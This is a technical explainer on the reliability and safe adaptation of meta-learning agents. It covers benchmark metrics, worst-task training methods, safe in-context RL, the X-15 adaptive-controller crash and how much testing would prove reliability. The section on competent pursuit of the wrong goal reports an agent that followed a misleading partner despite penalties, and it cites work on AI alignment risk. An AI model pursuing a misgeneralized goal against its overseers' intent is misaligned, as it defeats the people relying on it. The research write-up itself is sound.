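Predictability affects the choice between C and D. At best, C can assign 90% confidence every time, which scores 0.91. D could assign 100% to the tasks it can do and 0% to the others, and score a perfect 1.00. But if D also assigns 90% every time, it too scores 0.91, and its owner gets no warning of which tasks it will fail.

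The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score has a similar weakness, since it gives 0.99 both to an agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks and to one that commits a minor violation on 4%.

Two of these dimensions need adjusting for an agent that adapts. Robustness depends on when the tester measures it. In the earlier example, the robot's success rate fell from 95% to 20% when it met a sliding cupboard door, then recovered to 90% with practice. Its robustness is 0.21 just after the change and 0.95 after adaptation, and a buyer needs both figures. Scoring agents on the similarity of their actions can also penalise useful exploration, since a robot may search a room in a different order each time and always find the goal. Rabanser and colleagues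 accept that users may leave this part out when they value variety.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models, which are not classical meta-reinforcement learners, attempted every task five times, which measures consistency rather than learning. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the tools' data.

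Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, and they committed fewer violations, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

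The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the violations. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could, so the results may overstate the reliability of agents that run at higher settings. Using only five attempts per task also biases outcome consistency upwards. C would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because with so few attempts the results on many tasks look more consistent than they are. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra and its competitors have narrowed the gap.

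Reliability has to be measured separately until accuracy is perfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as C and D. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

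For consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Highly accurate agents therefore have to be fairly consistent, so outcome consistency is not independent of accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. The objection is much weaker for robustness and safety. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks as originally worded may do far worse when someone rewords them, and its failures on the other 1% may include deleting a customer's records.

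### Measuring the worst tasks

None of these overall scores shows that D is useless on a tenth of its tasks. For this, Greenberg and colleagues apply CVaR to tasks instead of episodes:

$$J_{\alpha}=\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}^{\text{tasks}}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{task}]\big)$$

where $R$ is the agent's return over a whole session. The calculation first averages the sessions on each task and then averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the tasks. With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the result on the single worst task.

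The order of the two steps matters. If a tester pools all the attempts and takes the worst 10%, both C and D score 0, because a tenth of each agent's attempts are failures. Both also score 0 if each task gets only one attempt. Even with five attempts per task, C's worst 10% of tasks would appear to average about 0.62 instead of 0.90, because selecting the lowest results also selects tasks on which C was unlucky.

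Papers also use $\alpha$ in opposite ways. Greenberg and colleagues write $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ for the worst 5% of tasks, and several later papers write $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ for the same thing. The results below give the percentage of tasks instead of $\alpha$.

### Can training improve the worst tasks?

Training can improve an agent's results on its worst tasks, though often only slightly and sometimes while lowering the average considerably. The obvious method is to run a batch of tasks and learn only from those with the lowest returns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, learning only from the worst episodes can push the policy in the wrong direction. Most modern algorithms compare each return with a learned estimate of the expected return, and this comparison becomes biased because changing the policy also changes how likely the bad episodes are. Greenberg and colleagues prove that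 this bias disappears in meta-RL when the worst cases are selected by task, because the policy does not affect which tasks come up.

The method still failed in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. When the runner's mass varied, the agent averaged 38 points on the worst 5% of tasks, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD, the ordinary meta-RL method it was built on. At this setting the method discards 95% of the data, and they suggest the remaining batches were too small to learn from.

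Their main method, Robust Meta RL (RoML), learns from every task it runs but runs difficult ones more often. After each batch, it finds the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns and shifts sampling towards similar ones. In the robot experiments, a fifth of each batch still came from the original distribution so that the agent wouldn't forget the easier tasks.

A small navigation test shows the effect on behaviour. The agent could reach its goal over a short, exposed bridge or by a longer, safer path. Rain made the bridge slippery, to a degree that varied between tasks. VariBAD learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell off, while RoML took the longer path.

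Greenberg and colleagues tested RoML on simulated robots, adding it to VariBAD in 12 sets of tasks and to PEARL in six, with 30 training runs each. The table shows some of the results. Higher returns are better.

| Tasks and original method | Worst 5%, original | Worst 5%, with RoML | Average, original | Average, with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
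| HalfCheetah, varying body (VariBAD) | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Humanoid, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| HalfCheetah, varying mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| HalfCheetah, varying body (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

RoML improved the result on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons, which is strong evidence that it works as designed. But some of the gains were tiny, and the average improved in only five comparisons. With VariBAD, the losses in average return were usually modest, but in the last row, adding RoML to PEARL lowered the average return by 13% and improved the result on the worst tasks by 1%. A developer who adds RoML should therefore check both the average and the result on the worst tasks.

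Later methods try to find the hard tasks with less computation. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to predict a task's difficulty from the agent's recent results. Its method, PDTS, can screen 64 candidate tasks for every one it trains on, without running the others. An earlier method of this type, MPTS, collapsed in one test with only eight candidates per training task because it kept choosing nearly identical hard tasks, so PDTS also favours variety within each batch.

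Qu and colleagues added each method to PEARL and measured returns on the worst 5% of HalfCheetah tasks:

| Tasks | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying body | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Varying mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

PDTS improved on plain PEARL by about 17% and 16%. In separate experiments with MAML, PDTS had average returns comparable to ordinary training, while a method that learned only from the worst tasks in each batch lost more average return. Training for the single worst task is more extreme, and *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier experiments that this reduces average performance too much.

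These predictions can be out of date, because a model trained on past results estimates which tasks were hard before the agent's latest update, and the order may have changed since. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent method, trains the model to predict difficulty one update ahead. Its clearest gain was on a simulated walker that has to match a target speed. The return on the worst 10% of tasks was −1.5 (standard error 7.2), compared with −27.9 (19.1) for MPTS and −34.2 (20.7) for ordinary training. On HalfCheetah it beat MPTS by only 3.8 points, which could easily be chance, and on a reaching task the method that learns from the worst tasks in each batch did slightly better. On the walker, the new method took 8% longer to run than ordinary training.

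All of these methods protect against the worst tasks in a distribution that the developer has chosen. RoML needs to know that distribution and control which tasks come up in training. PDTS assumes that tasks with similar settings are about equally difficult. PDTS may help a little beyond the training range. Qu and colleagues tested agents in a lunar-lander game on settings just outside that range, and those trained with PDTS lost less performance than those trained with the alternatives, although these agents didn't practise before they were scored. But none of the methods adds new kinds of task, such as the sliding door.

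### A reliability profile for an adapting agent

None of the measures above was designed to describe everything that can go wrong as an agent adapts, so the profile below combines them. It is not an established standard. It requires several sessions on each task, all with the same starting memory and the same adaptation budget of $H$ episodes.

| Part of the profile | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
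| Spread of adaptation curves | for each episode number, the median and interquartile range over sessions, tasks and meta-training runs, reported separately |
| Worst-task result | average score in episode $H$ for each task, then the average of the worst 10% of tasks |
| Getting worse with experience | share of sessions whose last score is below the first by more than a margin chosen in advance, and the largest drawdown |
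| Calibration about adaptation | predictability score for the agent's stated chance of success in one further episode |
| Violations per episode | average number of violations in each episode, by severity |

Two invented agents, E and F, show why the spread isn't enough. Both practise on ten tasks and raise their average success rate from 0.40 to 0.80. E improves from 0.40 to 0.80 on every task, while F reaches 1.00 on eight tasks but falls to 0 on the other two.

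| Result | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, first and last episodes | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| Interquartile range over tasks, last episode | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate on the worst 10% of tasks, last episode | 0.80 | 0 |
| Tasks on which practice made the agent worse | 0% | 20% |

The interquartile range excludes the lowest quarter of the results, so it doesn't reflect either of F's failures. The worst-task result does, and the last row shows that F could do these tasks some of the time before it practised. An agent that never learned a task may need more training, whereas if practice made the agent worse, its owner could restore its starting memory.

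Some sessions will end worse than they began purely by chance. In a quarter of its sessions, an agent that learns nothing and has a constant 50% success rate will succeed in the first episode and fail in the last. The tester should compare the agent being tested with a memoryless one of similar skill, or use a graded score instead of a success-or-failure one.

A calibration test should mainly check whether the agent can tell that it has finished learning. If F states an 80% chance of success on every task, it is right on average and scores 0.84, but its owner can't tell which two tasks to take away from it. If it states 100% on the eight tasks it completes and 0% on the other two, it scores 1.00. Language models can state a probability when asked, but developers would have to add such an output to most classical meta-RL agents, perhaps by training another network to predict success from the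 session so far. The test should include unfamiliar kinds of task, where an agent can be confident and wrong, like the robot whose goal was behind it.

The profile counts violations separately for each episode because an agent may commit most of them early, while it is still exploring. An average over a long deployment would make these look rare, even though every new customer would face them in the first few episodes.

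## What can go wrong while the agent is still adapting?

An agent on a new task has to act before it knows what is dangerous, and its final score may not reflect the harm it does while learning. Suppose two household robots each spend 20 episodes learning to load an unfamiliar dishwasher. Both end with a 95% success rate and no breakages, so their last-episode scores are the same, but one broke two glasses along the way and the other broke thirty. Cumulative reward shows this difference only if it includes a penalty for breakages, and even then a robot can offset the penalty by loading more plates.

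### A budget for harm

For this reason, researchers often keep harm separate from reward. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent receives a second number after each action, the *cost*, which might be 1 for a broken glass and 0 otherwise. The user sets a budget $B$ for the cost of an episode. Over $H$ episodes on a new task, the aim is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H}G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau_k)\big]\le B\;\text{ for every }k$$

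where $G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward in episode $k$ and $C(\tau_k)$ is the total cost.

The constraint applies to each episode separately, so a robot can't make up for a destructive first episode by being careful later. But it limits only the expected damage. If the limit is two broken glasses per episode, a robot that breaks none in nine episodes out of ten and twenty in the tenth still meets it. The limit also resets with every episode, so twenty episodes allow forty broken glasses. This suits small harms that people can tolerate in moderation much better than serious ones such as a gas leak.

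### Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning

This version of the constraint comes from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, SCARED, trains an agent to stay within a budget while it adapts with fixed weights. The agent's memory holds the costs and rewards of its earlier actions. The agent also receives a running balance, the *cost-to-go*, which starts each episode at $B$ and falls by the amount of each cost. If hitting an obstacle costs 1, a robot with a budget of 5 that has hit two obstacles has 3 left.

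In meta-training, SCARED draws a task and a budget at random and runs a series of episodes. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\right]-\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C(\tau_k)]-B\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the highest-cost episode is over budget and falls when every episode is under it. Low-cost episodes don't offset high-cost ones. With a budget of 5, two episodes that cost 9 and 1 average 5, but the penalty is still $4\lambda$. Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process converges, the resulting policy is the best one that meets every constraint, but they don't prove that it converges. Training can enforce the constraints only on the tasks it includes.

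The main tests use a dark room, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and, for example, 25 hidden obstacles. The agent starts in the middle and observes only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A continuous version uses a simulated point or car robot. Goals and obstacles cluster near the middle of the room in training and near the edges in testing. Another set of tests gives two simulated runners target speeds that were not used in training but lie within the training range.

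SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in every environment, and it outperformed the alternatives. One alternative, which learned by imitating the recorded progress of another safe learner, came fairly close in the grid. But in the continuous rooms its cost didn't fall, and with one of the runners its cost rose while its reward dropped. MAML with a penalty for costs failed to become both safe and successful. Raising SCARED's cost budget consistently raised its total reward, which shows that caution reduces reward. Nearly all its episodes stayed within the budget.

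These results are good evidence that an agent can learn from its own record where familiar hazards are. The first episodes were still the least safe, and the shift from middle to edge is milder than the paper's mathematics might suggest. The proof that training and test layouts stop overlapping applies as a parameter $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but the experiments used $\alpha=0.5$. At that value, by the formula in the main text, a corner was about 17 times less likely than the middle to hold an obstacle in training, so corner obstacles were uncommon but possible.

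The length of the agent's memory also matters. The agent did worse when the researchers cut its memory from 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 episodes in the grid, to 150, enough for five. A deployed agent that drops old records could run into an obstacle it had already found. A deployed agent also needs a signal for each harm as it happens. Moeini and colleagues warn that their method doesn't eliminate the risk from hazards nobody has modelled.

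### What do the guarantees assume?

SCARED can't guarantee safety on a new task. Some methods do have proven guarantees, but the guarantees differ. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding et al., 2024) gives an upper bound on constraint violations averaged over tasks, and the bound gets tighter as the tasks become more alike. Such a bound is useful to a company with a thousand similar kitchens, but it guarantees little about the most unusual kitchen.

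*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) aims for safety at every point during adaptation. Meta-training produces a starting policy that is safe over the task distribution, and each update then uses an exact formula that improves the policy while keeping it within the constraints. Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing, so the guarantee need not slow computation. But the agent has to collect its first data with the starting policy, before it has learned anything about the new task, so that policy must already be safe there. This is plausible for a task like those in training, but not for an unforeseen kind of change.

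Moeini and colleagues tested Xu and Zhu's method and found that it didn't reduce violations, even on the speed tasks. The proof could still be correct, because a test can break one of its assumptions or estimate costs from too little data. But the result shows that a user can't rely on the proof without checking whether it applies.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) forbids violations on the test task and asks how much experience the agent then needs. The theorem relies on *Slater's condition*, which means that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. With a probability chosen in advance, the agent explores safely and ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy after a number of samples that grows roughly as

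$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the safety margin, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $C$ measures the complexity of the tasks. With the other terms fixed, halving the safety margin quadruples the number of samples. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, multiplies the number of samples by 100,000. Worst-case formulas like this usually overstate what a particular run needs, but they show why safe adaptation gets slow when the safety margin is small.

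*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) replaces the average budget with a rule for every state, and defines safety in terms of what the agent knows as well as where it is. For example, a robot rolling towards a staircase may be able to stop if the floor is dry but not if it is wet. If it doesn't know which, it should slow down early enough to stop in either case. The method learns which combinations of position and knowledge still leave a safe way out, but it can protect the robot only from possibilities included in the robot's model of the task.

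### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also adapt skilfully towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several locations in the correct order, which it didn't know. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and could observe both. In training, a partner sometimes showed the correct order and then disappeared. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the route and continue alone.

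The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent followed this partner despite the penalties it received, and did far worse than random behaviour. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it even remembered a wrong route well enough to repeat it after the partner had gone.

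This is unsurprising, according to the second paper, because the agent had met only near-perfect partners in training. Its training hadn't prepared it for a partner being wrong, just as training in the earlier Bayesian example hadn't prepared the agent for a goal behind the robot. The suggested remedy was to train with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different goals. That would probably help with bad partners, but not with other misleading shortcuts.

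*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from ordinary incompetence. Better predictions should help a robot that fails because it predicts the effects of its actions badly, but they may only make a robot with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. A tester can't identify the type of failure from a low score alone and has to look at what the agent did.

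This experiment is now several years old and involved a small agent in a simulated world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats the problem as serious, but its example is also from 2022. In that example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin that was usually there. The experiments show that such failures are possible even when the reward is correct, but not how often current agents fail this way while adapting.

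### The X-15 crash

Aircraft engineers met some of these problems decades before meta-RL existed. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where the air is so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had a self-adjusting controller called the MH-96. The controller's main setting, the *gain*, determined how far it moved a control surface to correct a given error in the aircraft's motion. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a set size.

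The aircraft responded in nearly the same way across very different flight conditions, and the designers didn't need precise knowledge of its aerodynamics. NASA reported high reliability over 65 flights. But the gain sometimes went past the critical level, and the aircraft's motion then became unstable.

The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. A minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned sideways and later went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds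 later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control, but evidence suggests that he forgot while under an extremely high workload. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. Ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also stress how faults in the power supply, controls and instruments affected the pilot's decisions.

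An earlier analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008), gave the controller a larger role in the crash. It simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one side. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had but, unlike the real one, didn't recover from the spin. The analysis used the radio transcript, without recorded flight data, and the 80% loss was an assumption. The simulation therefore shows how such a fault could cause a crash, but it is weaker evidence of what happened that day than the later reconstruction from flight data.

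Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern controller that handled the simulated fault, and concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such controllers. That conclusion goes well beyond what one simulated fault can show, especially since misleading instruments and human decisions also contributed to the accident.

### Controllers that came with a proof

By around 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these controllers could still fail on real machines. The proofs were valid, but they assumed that the designer knew certain basic facts about how the machine responds to control, and real machines have fast vibrations that the designer's model leaves out.

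The failure comes from the rule for adjusting the controller's settings $k$:

$$\text{rate of change of }k=\Gamma\,w(t)\,e(t)$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the actual and the desired output, $w$ is another measured signal and $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose a steady hum from the power supply gets into both signals, so that $w$ contains $c\sin(\omega t)$ and $e$ contains $a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$. The product of these two has an average of

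$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos\varphi$$

A disturbance keeps pushing an adaptive controller's settings in one direction unless its net effect on them happens to be zero. In one simulation, the output seemed to have settled while a setting kept drifting, until the system became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delayed the failure. When it was halved, the controller lasted about four times as long.

Later work removed some of these weaknesses. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that keeping the settings within fixed bounds works despite unmodelled dynamics. The proof covers linear systems whose full state the controller can measure, so users must still check that these conditions hold.

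### How far does the comparison go?

The comparison with adaptive control is closest for agents that update their weights during deployment, as MAML does. Their actions affect the data they learn from, which affects their next actions, so a small error can grow. Acceptable performance doesn't prove that the learning process is stable, as in Rohrs and colleagues' simulations of adaptive controllers.

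It is looser for agents such as RL² and SCARED, whose weights don't change, because they have no gain that can grow without limit. They can still get stuck on a wrong belief or, if they keep their memory between tasks, accumulate errors.

Two other differences make learned agents harder to protect. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each axis of motion, which an engineer could plot and limit, but a neural network has millions of parameters with no obvious individual meaning. Control engineers also have at least incomplete equations for the aircraft, while nobody has equations for a stranger's kitchen. However, many learned agents work slowly enough for a person to step in, whereas the X-15 pilot had only seconds to react.

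### Safeguards and the speed they cost

One safeguard is to limit how far the policy can move in one update. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) keeps each update inside a *trust region*, a neighbourhood of the current policy where estimates of reward and cost should still be roughly right. But an agent that needs ten small steps instead of one large one has to collect data ten times, and even a small step can be unsafe if the agent is already close to violating a safety constraint.

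A stricter rule is to check that each new policy is safe before using it. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proves that its method moves from one safe policy to another with high probability, provided it runs enough episodes before each update. As an example of how many episodes that can take, suppose the budget is 5, a policy's true average cost is 4, and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3. To keep two standard errors of the estimated average within the margin of 1, a tester needs $(2\times3/1)^2=36$ episodes. If the true average cost is 4.5, the tester needs 144. An agent that is supposed to adapt within five episodes can't run this check, so most of its safety has to come from what it learned beforehand.

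When an agent's weights are fixed, developers have no updates to limit, but they can limit its actions, for example by capping a robot's speed and grip force during the first episodes on a new task. The robot then learns little about what happens at full speed, so developers have to lift the cap in stages.

A fallback controller takes over when the adaptive one performs badly. Rohrs and colleagues recommended using adaptive controllers only where a known stable backup or another "safety net" could guarantee control. The agent usually learns nothing about its own policy while the fallback is acting. If the fallback cuts short half of the early episodes, the agent needs about twenty attempts to complete ten full practice episodes. The X-15 shows that someone or something also has to switch to the fallback in time. A pilot in a spinning aircraft may forget to switch, so an automatic trigger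 is safer, as long as the fallback can handle the new situation. A household robot's fallback can often be to stop, which isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

The agent can also stop adapting, or ask for help, when it is uncertain. In a commentary on Rohrs and colleagues' paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested switching adaptation off when the data isn't informative enough, and summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data." The agent then keeps its old behaviour for longer, which is a problem if that behaviour no longer works.

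A safeguard triggered by uncertainty is unlikely to stop an agent that is confidently wrong, such as the one that followed the bad partner. A separate monitor that counted penalties could have stopped it without access to its beliefs. But early failures are a normal part of exploring. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of its first attempts, a monitor that stops it after three failures in a row will interrupt one session in eight after the third attempt. A higher threshold would interrupt fewer useful sessions but let harmful ones run longer.

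## How much testing would show that an adapting agent is reliable?

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 new tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. For an adapting agent, one test is a whole session on a new task, from a fresh memory to the end of the adaptation budget. Published robot evaluations are far smaller, usually 10 to 60 trials according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026).

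### What a clean record rules out

If a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of sessions, the chance of $n$ clean sessions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
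|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that after 20 successes in 20 trials the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%. The survey uses a two-sided interval, so its lower bound is slightly below the 86.1% given by the formula above.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions, ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 target, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 sessions. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would have needed about 4,700 tests to show that the agent meets the target. Adding 1,700 tests after seeing the failure isn't valid, because the 95% confidence level holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance or uses a method designed for early stopping.

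### Why the number of tasks matters most

Thirty episodes in one kitchen are not independent tests, even if the tester wipes the agent's memory between them, because they share the same cupboards and floor. An agent that can't open those cupboards will probably fail every time.

Suppose a tester collects $m$ results per task, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results from the same task have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

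$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The bracket is called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the number of independent tests they are worth. With 100 tasks, 30 results on each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+29\times0.5=15.5$. The 3,000 tests are then worth about 194, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Spreading the same 3,000 tests over more tasks helps a great deal:

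| Tasks × tests per task | Design effect | Effective tests | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 30 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 300 × 10 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 × 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Repeating tests on the same tasks adds little information. At this correlation, 100 tasks can never give more information than 200 independent tests, no matter how many times the tester repeats them.

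The calculation is approximate. If the agent never fails, the results are all the same and can't be used to estimate the correlation. The tester has to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or assume the worst case, $\rho=1$, and count only tasks, not sessions. A hundred tasks without a failure then give a limit of 3%. Repeated sessions are still useful for the reliability profile.

Tasks can be alike, such as a hundred kitchens in one apartment block. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators, or run continuously. It adds that when results vary mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be more useful than training more copies of the agent.

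Even 3,000 independent tasks support a claim only about the distribution they were drawn from. Suppose the upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary kitchens is 0.1%, but 1% of customers have a type of sliding door that the tests never included. If the robot fails in all of those kitchens, its overall failure rate could be about 1.1%, and more tests from the original distribution wouldn't reduce the 1% that comes from those doors.

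### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced testing times this long well before adaptive agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer whose permitted probability of failure was one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

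Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than independence predicts. A learned agent and a learned monitor may also not fail independently. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the combination look more reliable than it is.

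Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. The first test would take only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths.

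The Drive later reported on a study of about 50 million autonomous miles driven by Waymo's cars. The study found fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, though the available data had serious limitations. But 50 million miles is too few to show a lower death rate. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

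One objection is that these calculations start from complete ignorance. According to a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, nobody would build an autonomous car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose an agent's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester who began 50% sure of the lower rate should be 71% sure, and one who began 95% sure should be 98% sure. The objection is sound, but most of the second tester's confidence did not come from the tests. The message also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. For an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task, there may be little to base the initial confidence on.

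### Searching for failures

A tester can save effort by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this on simulated humanoid agents that had learned to stand without falling. The median agent fell once in 110,000 random episodes. The team trained a network to predict failures from records of weaker versions of the agent, saved earlier in training. They then drew many random starting positions and tested the agent on the one the network rated most dangerous. This reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall to 33. On a driving task, the median number needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

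Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are. For that, the team used *importance sampling*, which tests dangerous situations more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the natural probability of situation $x_i$, $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent.

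Suppose 1% of kitchens have wet floors, and a tester makes half of 1,000 test floors wet. Each failure on a wet floor then counts as $0.01/0.5=0.02$ of a failure. If the robot slips in 20 of the wet tests and never fails in the dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 0.04%. Random testing would need 2,500 tests on average to see one such failure. But with only 500 dry tests, the failure rate on dry floors could still be as high as 0.6%. A thousand random tests would have included about 990 dry floors and lowered that limit to 0.3%. Importance sampling gives a more precise estimate of the failures a tester expects, but it can leave more uncertainty about the others.

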